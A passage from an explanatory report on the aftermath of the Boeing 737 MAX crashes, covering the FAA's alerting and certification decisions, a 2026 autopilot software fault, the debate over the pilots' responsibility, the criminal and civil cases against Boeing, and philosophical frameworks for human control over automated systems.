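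The FAA's first argument for the older alerting system is its record. The MAX's alerts are largely those of the NG, which had flown more than 170 million hours by 2020. When a caution comes on, a master caution light and a small panel in front of each pilot show which part of the cockpit to look at. Boeing's records of stick shaker activations around takeoff also offer some support, since nearly all of those crews turned back, diverted or flew on.

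Sharing the alerts also helps because pilots at many airlines fly both the NG and the MAX. A pilot who has learned one way of finding a fault could be slower in an aircraft that presents it differently. A new system would need its own testing, could introduce new faults and, as Air France flight 447 suggests, might still leave the crew to work out the cause.

The FAA also argues that repeated MCAS activations were by far the largest cause of the crews' workload, and that without them a trained crew should be able to manage the remaining alerts. This is plausible for flight 610, since crews who re-flew it in a simulator with MCAS inactive coped well.

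The main weakness in the argument from the NG's record is that most of those hours were uneventful. An alerting system matters most in the rare cases when several things seem to go wrong at once, and even a large number of ordinary flights reveals little about how well it works then. The NG also had no MCAS, and its crews could usually take their time over a false stick shaker. Their success therefore does not show how well the alerts would help a crew that had to identify a fault quickly.

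The additions that Congress required address the failure that caused the two crashes, but a fault elsewhere could still set off several warnings without indicating their common cause. The case for keeping the older alerts is good where engineers have foreseen a failure and designed it out. It is weaker for failures that nobody has foreseen, and before October 2018 Boeing had not properly analysed the combination of a faulty vane and repeated MCAS activations.

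### New rules for safety assessments

The 2020 law also introduced requirements for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Some of the documents the FAA reviewed for the original MCAS had omitted its expansion to low speeds, one problem that better documentation addresses.

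In August 2024, the FAA adopted another rule, which standardised how manufacturers assess the safety of airliner systems, including flight controls. The rule mainly covers equipment failures and combinations of them, especially faults that stay hidden until something else fails. Common criteria make it harder for a manufacturer to treat similar hazards differently in different systems. But the criteria alone cannot establish how pilots will react, so a manufacturer that overestimates how well the crew will respond can still underrate a hazard's severity.

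The NTSB asked for better evidence about pilots in 2019, and the FAA's response to its seven recommendations has been uneven. In November 2020, the FAA reported the most progress on the first. It had reviewed the MAX's safety analysis, including the hazard ratings for failures that trigger alerts, and had assessed the crew's workload with the revised procedures. It was still developing a plan for the second and third, which extend the same check to other airliners and to foreign regulators. It said it would consider the remaining four, on methods for testing assumptions about pilots and on diagnostic tools, in a wider programme of research and possible rule changes.

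In its statement on the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) said the improvements it had required addressed the 2020 law and NTSB recommendations, but it did not specify which recommendations. The synthetic angle-of-attack system partly provides the diagnostic tools the NTSB wanted, because it can help to identify a bad sensor. But the NTSB asked for tools that would help with failures in general, on all airliners. The approval of two new 737 models also does not show whether manufacturers of other aircraft have rechecked their assumptions about pilots.

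### Certification of the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. It had required changes to the flight control software and crew alerts. It had also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it.

The MAX 10 followed on 20 October. Boeing had unveiled it in 2017 and, in November 2023, still expected to deliver the first one in 2024. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) reports that the FAA required an enhanced angle-of-attack system, and calls the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 law. This is compatible with the exemption because Congress had amended the law, so the MAX 10 complies without the kind of alerting system that Congress first demanded.

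Boeing expected to begin deliveries in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Airlines had ordered 1,555 of the aircraft, more than 30 percent of the MAXs Boeing had yet to deliver.

Certification also triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that, from October 2027, a MAX must have the additions to receive its first airworthiness certificate, and that aircraft already in service must have them by October 2029. Until October 2027, Boeing may legally deliver aircraft without the additions, provided that their owners modify them by the 2029 deadline.

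At the end of 2026, most of the retrofit is still to be done. The FAA planned to certify the additions on the MAX 10, then on the other models, and to make sure Boeing gave airlines the instructions in time. Boeing intends to introduce the enhanced angle-of-attack system across the family. The FAA will monitor the work on aircraft registered in the United States, while other countries' regulators are responsible for theirs. Some MAX pilots could fly until late 2029 without the new means of silencing a false warning, more than ten years after flight 302 crashed.

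### The software fault of September 2026

The MAX 10's approval came shortly after a dispute over a different software fault. On 26 September 2026, CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported that an automated flight guidance system could disengage during a go-around, when pilots abandon a landing and climb away. The fault could occur in rare cases after a precision approach with the autopilot on. Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue* reported that it came from a routine cockpit software update and could appear when the crew changed the planned route after the missed approach.

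When the software fault occurs, the autopilot drops to a simpler way of controlling pitch, which gives the crew more to do (Versprille, 2026, *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk*). In some cases pilots may have to fly by hand without certain autopilot functions. GE Aerospace supplies the software, and the FAA had certified the MAX 7 with the affected version in August. FAA head Bryan Bedford said the agency would not certify the MAX 10 until it had decided whether the fault was a safety risk.

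On 2 October, the FAA's Corrective Action Review Board decided that it was not. The FAA said, in a statement quoted by Versprille, that pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" and that the indications they receive were "clear and unambiguous". Boeing was to send airlines a bulletin on how to respond, including how to switch the automated navigation back on, and the FAA would draw attention to it with its own bulletin. The FAA said it would consider further action if it received new information.

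The same board had met in December 2018 and let the MAX keep flying with the original MCAS. Both times it temporarily accepted a known software fault, with written guidance for pilots until Boeing corrected the software. That similarity is a reason to examine the FAA's reasoning closely, but the two faults have different consequences if the crew responds late.

MCAS moved the stabilizer, and each uncorrected activation made the aircraft harder to control. The 2026 fault removes some automatic guidance but leaves the pilots' controls working normally. Pilots do not have to find and disconnect a system that is pushing the nose down, and the column and trim wheel do not get heavier if they wait. The FAA's claim that pilots keep full control is therefore much better supported than it would have been for MCAS.

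A delay could still matter because a go-around takes place close to the ground, and the crew may have to follow a set route to stay clear of terrain while they raise the flaps and landing gear and talk to controllers. Even with full control of the aircraft, pilots can fail to notice that it has left the intended path. Some industry officials worried that the extra steps could overload pilots already dealing with bad weather, according to Asianet Newsable.

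The FAA's second reason is meant to address this concern. If the indications are clear, the crew will know the guidance has stopped and can fly the aircraft themselves, which airline pilots train to do on a go-around. But Boeing had also expected pilots to recognise unwanted trim easily. The FAA's quoted statement cites no tests with airline crews, so outsiders must largely trust its judgement of the indications.

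Southwest and United told Boeing that they did not want new aircraft with the affected software and asked for an earlier version. Southwest, United, American and Alaska Airlines all said they were not flying any aircraft with the affected software, so their crews did not have to respond to the fault.

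## Disputes over the crews' conduct and legal responsibility, 2019–2026

While Boeing and the regulators were changing the aircraft, pilots, investigators and lawyers argued over who was to blame for the crashes. Some believed that a competent crew would have saved either aircraft. Others answered that no airline should have to depend on its crews to do so. Boeing has since paid penalties and damages in the American courts, but none of those cases has tested how well the pilots flew.

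### The case against the crews

Langewiesche (2019), a journalist and former professional pilot, made the best-known criticism of the pilots in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, a New York Times Magazine article. He treated the MCAS failure as a variant of a simple runaway trim. He faulted the pilots for flying too fast at low altitude without throttling back, and thought they had decided the outcome more than MCAS or the MAX had. His verdict, quoted in The Independent, was "a textbook failure of airmanship". He used "airmanship" to mean a pilot's feel for the aircraft and the judgement to fly it without a script.

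Langewiesche blamed the industry as well as the four pilots. According to the summary printed with the article, he considered an industry that puts unprepared pilots in the cockpit "just as guilty" as the malfunctions. In a passage reproduced in an online pilots' forum thread, *Boeing Board to Call for Safety Changes After 737 Max Crashes* (2019), he describes a pilot whose experience was "scripted", bounded by checklists and dependent on autopilots. He thought thousands of new pilots were like this, especially in countries where airlines were growing fast.

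The NTSB and the BEA made narrower criticisms in their comments on the Ethiopian investigation of the flight 302 crash. Both accepted that MCAS helped cause the crash, but Aviation Week reported that the NTSB argued the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures then in place. Their comments did not cover flight 610, whose crew had never heard of MCAS.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

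1. Pilots had a procedure for stopping unwanted trim.
2. The flight 043 crew used it and landed safely.
3. Both accident aircraft stayed controllable for minutes, which was long enough to use it.
4. The accident crews lost control because they mismanaged trim, speed, thrust or communication.

If all four are true, it seems to follow that competent crews would have saved both aircraft.

### Whether the pilots had a usable procedure

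The runaway stabilizer procedure existed before either crash and would have stopped MCAS on flight 610. But in June 2019 Chesley Sullenberger, the Hudson River pilot, told a House subcommittee that the intermittent trim had made the fault harder to recognise as a runaway. He called the design a trap that Boeing had set inadvertently. He had also flown re-creations of the accident flights in a MAX simulator, and said that even knowing what was coming, he could see how a crew might run out of time.

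The NTSB had a stronger case on flight 302, because Ethiopian Airlines had received Boeing's bulletin and the FAA's directive four months earlier. AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* reports that the airline also asked Boeing for more information about MCAS and received a reply dated 3 December 2018. The NTSB says this reply gave specific guidance on the bulletin and on which checklist to prioritize, which the two published notices had left unclear, but this does not show that the guidance reached the pilots.

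The NTSB also pointed to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, a procedure unrelated to MCAS. Crews should suspect their airspeed readings and begin this checklist when the stick shaker and the disagree alerts come on. Its memory items tell them to switch off the autopilot and the automatic throttle, then set a known pitch and thrust: 10 degrees nose-up and 80 percent fan speed with the flaps extended, or 4 degrees and 75 percent with the flaps up. The engines of flight 302 stayed at about 94 percent. A crew that had carried out these items would have flown more slowly, and the controls and trim wheel would have been easier to move, even if the crew did not know why the stabilizer was moving.

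The BEA made much the same point in comments it published in January 2023. It criticised the crew for not following the stall warning and unreliable airspeed procedures before MCAS first activated, and the captain for repeatedly trying to engage the autopilot when the stall procedure called for it to be off.

The NTSB's comments are the best evidence that flight 302's crew had a usable procedure, although they assume the crew could tell which one to use. The procedure for an approaching stall begins with lowering the nose, which is dangerous just after take-off if the warning is false. The procedure for unreliable airspeed begins instead with the suspicion that the instruments are wrong. The comments don't refute the agency's own 2019 explanation of how several alerts at once can keep a crew from finding the correct response.

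EAIB blamed Boeing for the choice the pilots faced. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes a list of contributing factors in which EAIB says that Boeing failed to consider uncommanded MCAS activation and assumed that pilots would deal with it using the column, the electric trim and the runaway stabilizer checklist. The first claim is overstated, since Boeing had considered the hazard and rated it "major", but Boeing did arrive at that rating by making this assumption about pilots.

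### What the flight 043 crew's success proves

The flight 043 crew had not been told that MCAS existed, but they stopped it and landed. Their flight is evidence against the claim that the fault was beyond human control.

But they had help that the other crews lacked. The captain, who was the one to recognise the runaway, knew about the new sensor and was free to watch the stabilizer. The crew also had a third pilot. RealKM, a knowledge-management magazine, makes the usual objection that flight 610 had none, but this slightly overstates the third pilot's part. Even with all this help, the crew took minutes rather than seconds to deal with the runaway, and an airline cannot count on any of it on an ordinary departure with two pilots.

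A single success is also weak evidence of how often other crews would succeed. If only one crew in 20 could handle the fault, the first crew to meet it would still have a 5 percent chance of landing safely. The record of all three crews is slightly more informative. If 99 crews in 100 would cope, as the FAA assumed in December 2018, the chance that at least two of three crews would crash is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. If nine in ten would cope, the chance is 2.8 percent. This calculation treats the crews as independent and typical, although their circumstances differed, so it cannot give a true success rate, but it does make a rate of 99 in 100 very hard to believe.

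The pilots in the two lost crews held valid licences, had passed their checks and were flying scheduled services for large airlines, so they belonged to the population on which Boeing's safety case depended. This is true even if, as someone who agrees with Langewiesche could argue, they were not typical and better pilots would have coped far more often.

### How long the aircraft stayed controllable

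On flight 610, the captain kept control through more than five minutes of repeated MCAS activations by trimming against them. But trimming every 15 seconds took up much of the attention he needed to work out what was wrong.

Investigators disagree about whether the crew of flight 302 could have kept control of the aircraft. EAIB's statement of the probable cause refers to MCAS's "unrecoverable activation system", and its draft report said in several places that MCAS had made control impossible. The NTSB objected that MCAS alone had not done so. According to AIN's summary of the NTSB's view, the aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had reduced thrust by hand and used the electric trim properly, and the column forces would then have stayed manageable even with the cutout switches in CUTOUT. The aviation safety website SKYbrary summarises the Ethiopian report in *B38M, en-route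 south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, which describes the crew's task as increasingly difficult and eventually impossible.

These accounts conflict less than the argument between the two agencies suggests. The NTSB describes what would have happened if the crew had trimmed fully and slowed down, while SKYbrary describes what happened after they did not do both. The aircraft gradually became impossible to recover as its speed rose and the mistrim remained. EAIB's word "unrecoverable" is therefore too strong for the first minute but reasonable for the last half-minute.

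The crew of flight 302 also had less usable time than the length of the flight suggests. The recording ended three minutes and 44 seconds after MCAS first activated. Before the final activation, the crew's electric trim was connected for only about 50 seconds of that time. For the rest, they had a trim wheel they could not turn usefully and a written instruction to leave the switches where they were.

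EAIB's draft also questioned whether the electric trim had worked at all. The NTSB replied that EAIB had given no facts to support this doubt and that the evidence showed the system working as intended. The recorded stabilizer movements support the NTSB's position, at least up to the cutout, because the captain's nine-second input raised the stabilizer by almost two units.

### Speed, thrust and communication on flight 302

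According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB found that the flight recorder showed only "minimal" use of electric trim, although trimming would have reduced the control forces. It also found that the pilots did not complete the procedures for unreliable airspeed, a stall warning or a runaway stabilizer. When the overspeed warning sounded, they did not disconnect the automatic throttle and reduce power. The BEA also criticised the crew's insufficient use of trim and their handling of thrust.

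The NTSB and EAIB also disagreed about why neither pilot had mentioned the disagree alerts. EAIB's draft inferred that the alerts had not appeared. The NTSB considered this inappropriate because it thought they had appeared, and it wanted EAIB to examine why the crew had not discussed or acted on them, given their workload, experience and training. The NTSB's reading is more likely, since the recorded differences were large enough to trigger both alerts.

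The NTSB proposed two causes, the MCAS commands and the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. It wanted EAIB to list as contributing factors Ethiopian Airlines' failure to prepare its crews and the object it believed had struck the sensor. Including the airline turned part of the criticism away from the two pilots. The NTSB argued that EAIB had missed a chance to improve other crews' training by leaving out the crew's performance.

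The NTSB had commented on two successive drafts, and EAIB made the dispute worse by linking only to the earlier, outdated comments in its final report. But EAIB had also changed the report significantly after the last draft the NTSB saw, so some of the NTSB's objections may not apply to the final text.

All three bodies had some interest in the outcome. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States, and a French company is a partner in the firm that makes the MAX's engines. France had less at stake than the other two countries, so the BEA's agreement with the NTSB carries some weight. The flight data also support the two agencies on both trim and thrust.

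A contributor to Flying, an American aviation magazine that Langewiesche had once written for, respected Langewiesche's technical knowledge but sided with Sullenberger. The contributor argued that people react unpredictably to a cascade of cockpit emergencies, so Boeing and the FAA had a duty to design for pilots' real limits. The airline pilot who writes the website Ask the Pilot thought Langewiesche's article unfair to the pilots, though he admired his earlier accident reporting (*Plane and Pilot*, 2019).

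### KNKT's nine contributing factors

KNKT had the most evidence about weaknesses in a crew, and it put those weaknesses in a long list. It defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. In paraphrase, KNKT gave these nine for flight 610:

1. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.
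2. Because of these assumptions, and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit, reliance on one sensor seemed acceptable and met the certification requirements.
3. That reliance left MCAS vulnerable to a false reading.
4. The manuals and training contained no guidance on MCAS and too little on the use of trim, which made it harder for crews to respond.
5. The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work, so the pilots could not report it and the mechanics could not use it to find the bad sensor.
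6. The company that repaired the replacement sensor miscalibrated it and did not notice.
7. KNKT could not establish that the engineer had tested the sensor properly after installing it, and nobody caught the error.
8. The flight 043 captain's log entry omitted the stick shaker and the runaway stabilizer procedure, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked that information.
9. The flight 610 crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls. The situation was difficult, and the pilots had problems with manual flying, checklists and communication that had already appeared in their training.

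Only the ninth of KNKT's nine factors concerns what the flight 610 crew did in the air. KNKT listed the factors in chronological order and did not rank them, so their number does not measure the pilots' share of responsibility. By KNKT's definition, correcting any one of several factors could have been enough to prevent the crash. A working test of the sensor would have prevented it, and the first officer might have done so by continuing to trim.

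The ninth factor partly supports Langewiesche, but the fourth and eighth explain why these pilots in particular lacked information that would have helped them. A better crew might have coped without it, as the previous evening's crew did, but Boeing and Lion Air had made the task harder than necessary.

In *Letter to the Editor*, his reply to Langewiesche, Sullenberger (2019) agreed that pilots must master the aircraft at all times and that poor training and inexperience are problems worldwide, but wrote that these problems did not excuse the design. The argument against the crews tends to overlook that a pilot's error and a manufacturer's error can both cause the same crash, and that proof of one is not evidence against the other.

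### Possible recovery and reliable recovery

The four premises, suitably qualified, show that recovery was possible on both flights, since a sequence of actions within the pilots' strength and formal authority would have saved the aircraft. That does not mean crews could be relied on to find it. Reliable recovery requires almost every crew that faces the fault, not just one, to manage it with the training and information it actually has.

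The FAA's own figures allow a rough estimate of what "almost every" would have to mean. Its guidance limits the probability of a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's December 2018 forecast implied one false MCAS activation per aircraft every 94 years, or one in about 282,000 flight hours if an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year. For crashes to stay within the one-in-a-billion limit, crews could fail to stop MCAS no more than once in about 3,500 activations.

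Nobody had evidence of anywhere near that success rate. The FAA had assumed one failure in every 100 activations, 35 times the acceptable rate, even for crews who had received its directive. Even if Langewiesche was right that good pilots would have coped, an airline fleet would have needed its pilots to cope with a consistency that no simulator programme had measured. Better training might have raised the success rate a great deal and still left it too low.

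This also explains why the NTSB's 2019 criticism of Boeing's assumptions about crews in general is consistent with its 2022 criticism of what the flight 302 crew did.

### The 2021 charge against Boeing

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing kept to certain terms. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts described and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion: a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' relatives.

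Prosecutors did not need to prove that the deception had caused a crash, so they had no reason to examine how the pilots had flown. But the deception did affect the pilots, because the two employees had misled the FAA staff who decided what training MAX crews needed.

The relatives, who had not been consulted about the agreement, asked the court to recognise them as victims of the crime, and Judge Reed O'Connor did so in October 2022. The chronology in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records his ruling that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" them. He reasoned that if Boeing had been honest, the FAA would have required more training, and the pilots could have responded adequately to MCAS.

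O'Connor found that Boeing's crime had left the crews unprepared, which is the closest any American court has come to deciding why they failed. However, he was ruling on who had rights as a victim, and he did not hold a trial on the pilots' conduct. A crime can also be a proximate cause of a death without being the only one.

### Forkner's acquittal

Mark Forkner, who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manuals, was the only person American prosecutors charged over the MAX. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021. Prosecutors alleged that he had learned of the low-speed version of MCAS in November 2016, hidden it from the FAA, and so defrauded airlines that bought the aircraft. Judge O'Connor dismissed two of the six counts before trial. On 23 March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted Forkner of the remaining four, all for wire fraud. His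 lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that the government had made him a scapegoat.

The jury gave no reasons, as is normal. The verdict meant that prosecutors had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner committed these frauds. The jurors did not have to decide whether pilots needed to know about MCAS, or whether the crews would have survived if the manuals had described it. Boeing's admission of responsibility for a deception by two employees still stood, even though the only one of them to face trial was acquitted.

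### From the rejected plea to the dismissal

The families' challenge to the 2021 agreement failed at first, and Boeing pleaded not guilty at a hearing in January 2023. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. This finding exposed the company to prosecution again, and in July it agreed to plead guilty.

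O'Connor rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024. He objected to how the government would choose an independent monitor for Boeing, including its consideration of diversity, and to the court's small role in supervising the monitor. His decision did not concern the pilots' conduct, and a guilty plea would not have settled any question about it, because Boeing was still charged with deceiving the FAA.

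In May 2025 the Justice Department and Boeing replaced the plea with a non-prosecution agreement. The appeals court put the cost to Boeing at $1.1 billion. The Seattle Times (2026) describes the terms as a fine, more money for a victims' compensation fund, and spending on quality and safety. This time Boeing would have no independent monitor and would have more influence over who checked its compliance.

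O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of the flying public, but he believed he had no authority to refuse. The families' lawyer claimed on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that O'Connor had essentially accepted many of his factual objections. The judge's words support that claim where it concerns the quality of the deal.

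The families appealed, and three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended that agreement. They also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement and had not misled them. They held that the law on victims' rights gave them no power to decide whether the dismissal was in the public interest. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported in May that the court had refused to rehear the case.

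The judges mentioned the crews once, writing in their summary of the facts that "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS had caused the crashes. They took this statement from an earlier opinion, and nothing in the appeal depended on it. It describes flight 610 fairly well but is less accurate about flight 302, whose pilots, according to EAIB, knew of Boeing's instructions. It also omits the failed sensors and the design.

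### Boeing's acceptance of liability for flight 302

Boeing made the clearest statement about the pilots in the civil cases. In April 2019 its chief executive had defended MCAS and stressed that pilots could counter it with existing procedures. On 10 November 2021 the company signed a stipulation, a formal agreement in the lawsuit, with nearly all the families suing over flight 302. Boeing accepted responsibility for the crash and said it blamed no one else. According to FlightGlobal, it also promised not to "ascribe fault to" the captain or the first officer. Juries would hear that Boeing had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition, and that this was the proximate cause of the crash.

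AviationPros reported this as an explicit agreement that the pilots were not at fault. That fairly describes Boeing's legal position, but no judge or jury made that finding. Each side had practical reasons to sign. Rosenblatt explains in *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of Boeing 737 Max crash victim* that the families gave up punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the loss it caused. In return, they were assured of payment, and Boeing could not ask to move their cases to countries where awards might be smaller.

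Five days later, Judge Jorge Alonso of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the terms in the *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021). He recorded that Boeing accepted liability only for these lawsuits. He limited any trial to the compensation due for each death, ended the exchange of evidence about liability, and dismissed these families' claims against two suppliers, Rosemount Aerospace and Rockwell Collins. As a result, no trial in these lawsuits would examine the conduct of the pilots or Boeing.

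A lawyer for Boeing later described the reason for its admission more cautiously, telling a hearing that the company had accepted responsibility because the design of MCAS "contributed to these events" (Fortune, 2025). That wording allows for other causes, including the crews' errors. Boeing could consistently accept all the legal liability while believing that it had only partly caused the crashes.

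### The jury verdicts

Boeing settled most of the lawsuits confidentially, and the first one to reach a verdict did so in November 2025. PBS reported as jury selection began that the trial was not expected to examine liability. Three juries in Chicago have now made awards over flight 302:

| Victim | Verdict | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Shikha Garg, United Nations consultant | November 2025 | $28.45 million |
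| Samya Rose Stumo, aged 24 | May 2026 | $49.5 million |
| Mick Ryan, World Food Programme engineer | August 2026 | $29 million |

Fortune (2026) reports that jurors in the first two cases only had to calculate damages, because Boeing had accepted liability. The Stumo award included $21 million for her own pain and suffering. The size of these awards reflects what each person and family lost and is not evidence of whether the captain trimmed for long enough. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reports the award in the third case, which Ryan's widow had brought. She was also the first-named petitioner in the families' failed appeal over the criminal charge.

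The stipulation did not cover Lion Air. According to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Η Boeing καταδικάστηκε να καταβάλει 29 εκατομμύρια δολάρια στη χήρα άνδρα*, the last lawsuit over flight 610 was settled in late February 2026, and two over flight 302 were still open in August. No American jury has therefore considered the conduct of the flight 610 crew, even indirectly.

Stumo's family was one of two that refused to sign the stipulation. Their lawyers intend to appeal an earlier ruling so that they can seek punitive damages from Boeing executives and parts manufacturers. If the appeal succeeds, a court may have to hear the evidence about fault that the 2021 agreement kept out of the other trials. The executives and manufacturers could try to blame the pilots, since they never promised the family not to.

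## Theories of human override applied to the crashes

The argument over blame depends partly on how much control the pilots really had, and "control" can mean several things. Engineers, philosophers and social scientists have tried to define when a person really has authority over a machine. Four of their accounts are based on other cases, such as automated cars, military robots and a nuclear accident, so the three flights are an independent test of them.

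### Matching authority to ability

A framework from research on highly automated cars uses four terms for tasks that people and machines share:

- Control is the power to influence a situation so that it develops, or stays, as the person or machine in control prefers. It depends on a loop of perceiving, choosing an action and acting.
- Ability is having the means or skill to do those things. It includes resources such as time and tools as well as competence.
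- Authority is what a person or machine may do. Control authority is permission to carry out a given share of the task, and change authority is permission to alter how the task is shared.
- Responsibility is a duty assigned beforehand, for which someone may have to answer afterwards.

The framework's main rule is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

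responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

International and American rules gave the captain final authority over the aircraft throughout both flights, but the pilots' ability to control it dropped within seconds. On flight 610, they didn't have the information they needed to choose the right switches. On flight 302, the crew cut the power to the trim motor but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand.

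MCAS also had an unusual amount of change authority. In one of the framework's examples, the human may change how control is shared, while the machine may only propose a change. MCAS could take back control of the stabilizer after each pilot correction, without request or warning. The only documented way for the pilots to stop this also disabled their own electric trim.

The rule that authority should match ability does not specify whose ability counts. The flight 043 crew had both the authority and the ability to override MCAS, but Boeing needed that to be true of nearly every crew.

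### Tracking and tracing

Eight months before the first crash, two philosophers tried to define "meaningful human control", a popular phrase in debates about weapons that select their own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person there may have too little information, too few options or a false idea of what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions:

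- Tracking: the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts about the world.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may legitimately judge them for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. One of the philosophers' examples is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. MCAS had a similar flaw because it responded to the position of one vane, not to the angle of attack. The two matched as long as the vane worked, which hid the flaw on ordinary flights.

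MCAS failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition on these flights. The condition allows a system to follow its designers' reasons instead of the operator's, but MCAS followed neither. Boeing's engineers wanted it to act at high angles of attack, and it was acting at normal ones.

Whether MCAS met the tracing condition is harder to judge. By June 2016, Boeing engineers had discussed both faulty sensors and repeated activations, so some of them could arguably have understood the danger. But tracing also requires the same person to see that they are answerable for the system's effects. The philosophers describe how a gap can arise with weapons when programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to deal with them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Boeing's engineers similarly relied on pilots to handle a false activation, but the Lion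 Air pilots had never heard of MCAS.

Tracing also helps to decide when operators are at fault for their own ignorance. Drunk drivers may be unable to drive safely, but they are responsible for having chosen to drink. The philosophers say pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, so the Lion Air pilots were not at fault for knowing nothing about it. The flight 302 pilots had four months to study the notices and could have been better prepared. But even a careful reader would not have learned from the notices that the trim wheel might be too heavy to turn.

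### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of supervising a machine, which they take to be mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can have a sufficient effect on the relevant part of the world.
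- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, how to influence it and what would happen as a result.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role requires.

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Effective oversight therefore consists of this responsibility plus fitting intentions. All the conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the task.

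Nobody seriously doubts that the three crews had fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and adds that well-designed work can help keep overseers motivated. Such design matters more for someone who checks a computer's decisions all day than for pilots trying to save their own lives.

The flight 610 crew mainly lacked epistemic access. The cutout switches would have worked, but neither pilot knew the situation called for them. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, the pilots were therefore not morally responsible for failing to stop MCAS. That conclusion is reasonable for these pilots, but under the same definition, a pilot who had never bothered to learn the checklist would not be responsible either. Tracing handles that case better because it takes account of how the ignorance arose.

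On flight 302, the crew's causal power changed during the emergency. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. After the cutout, the trim wheel was nearly a pseudo-option. Reducing thrust and reconnecting the motor remained real options, but reconnecting the motor gave control of the stabilizer back to MCAS as well as to the pilots.

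### Operators who absorb the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a sociological account of blame. It uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold a human operator responsible for an automated system that the operator had only limited control over. Whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest operator.

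American law encourages this in aviation, according to Elish. Courts have consistently relied on the pilot's final authority when deciding who is liable, even though computers now do much of the flying. In the engineering framework's terms, pilots have kept the same responsibility with less control.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, for which she drew partly on an earlier article by Langewiesche, who later criticised the MAX crews. The aircraft's angle of attack became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was correct, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The MAX crews faced a similar problem, because trimming the nose up was correct but also reset MCAS for another activation.

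Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after highly publicised accidents. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, the manufacturer already bore the blame. The MAX case falls between the two. Critics publicly blamed the pilots, but Boeing accepted civil liability for flight 302, and American prosecutors charged only the company and one of its employees.

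Blame is misplaced only if the operator lacked control, so the concept cannot settle whether a particular criticism is unfair. The pilots of flight 302 had almost no control over the trim wheel, but they could have moved the thrust levers at any time. It is fairer to criticize their thrust setting than their failure to trim by hand, even though the captain's false speed display gave him reasons not to slow down.

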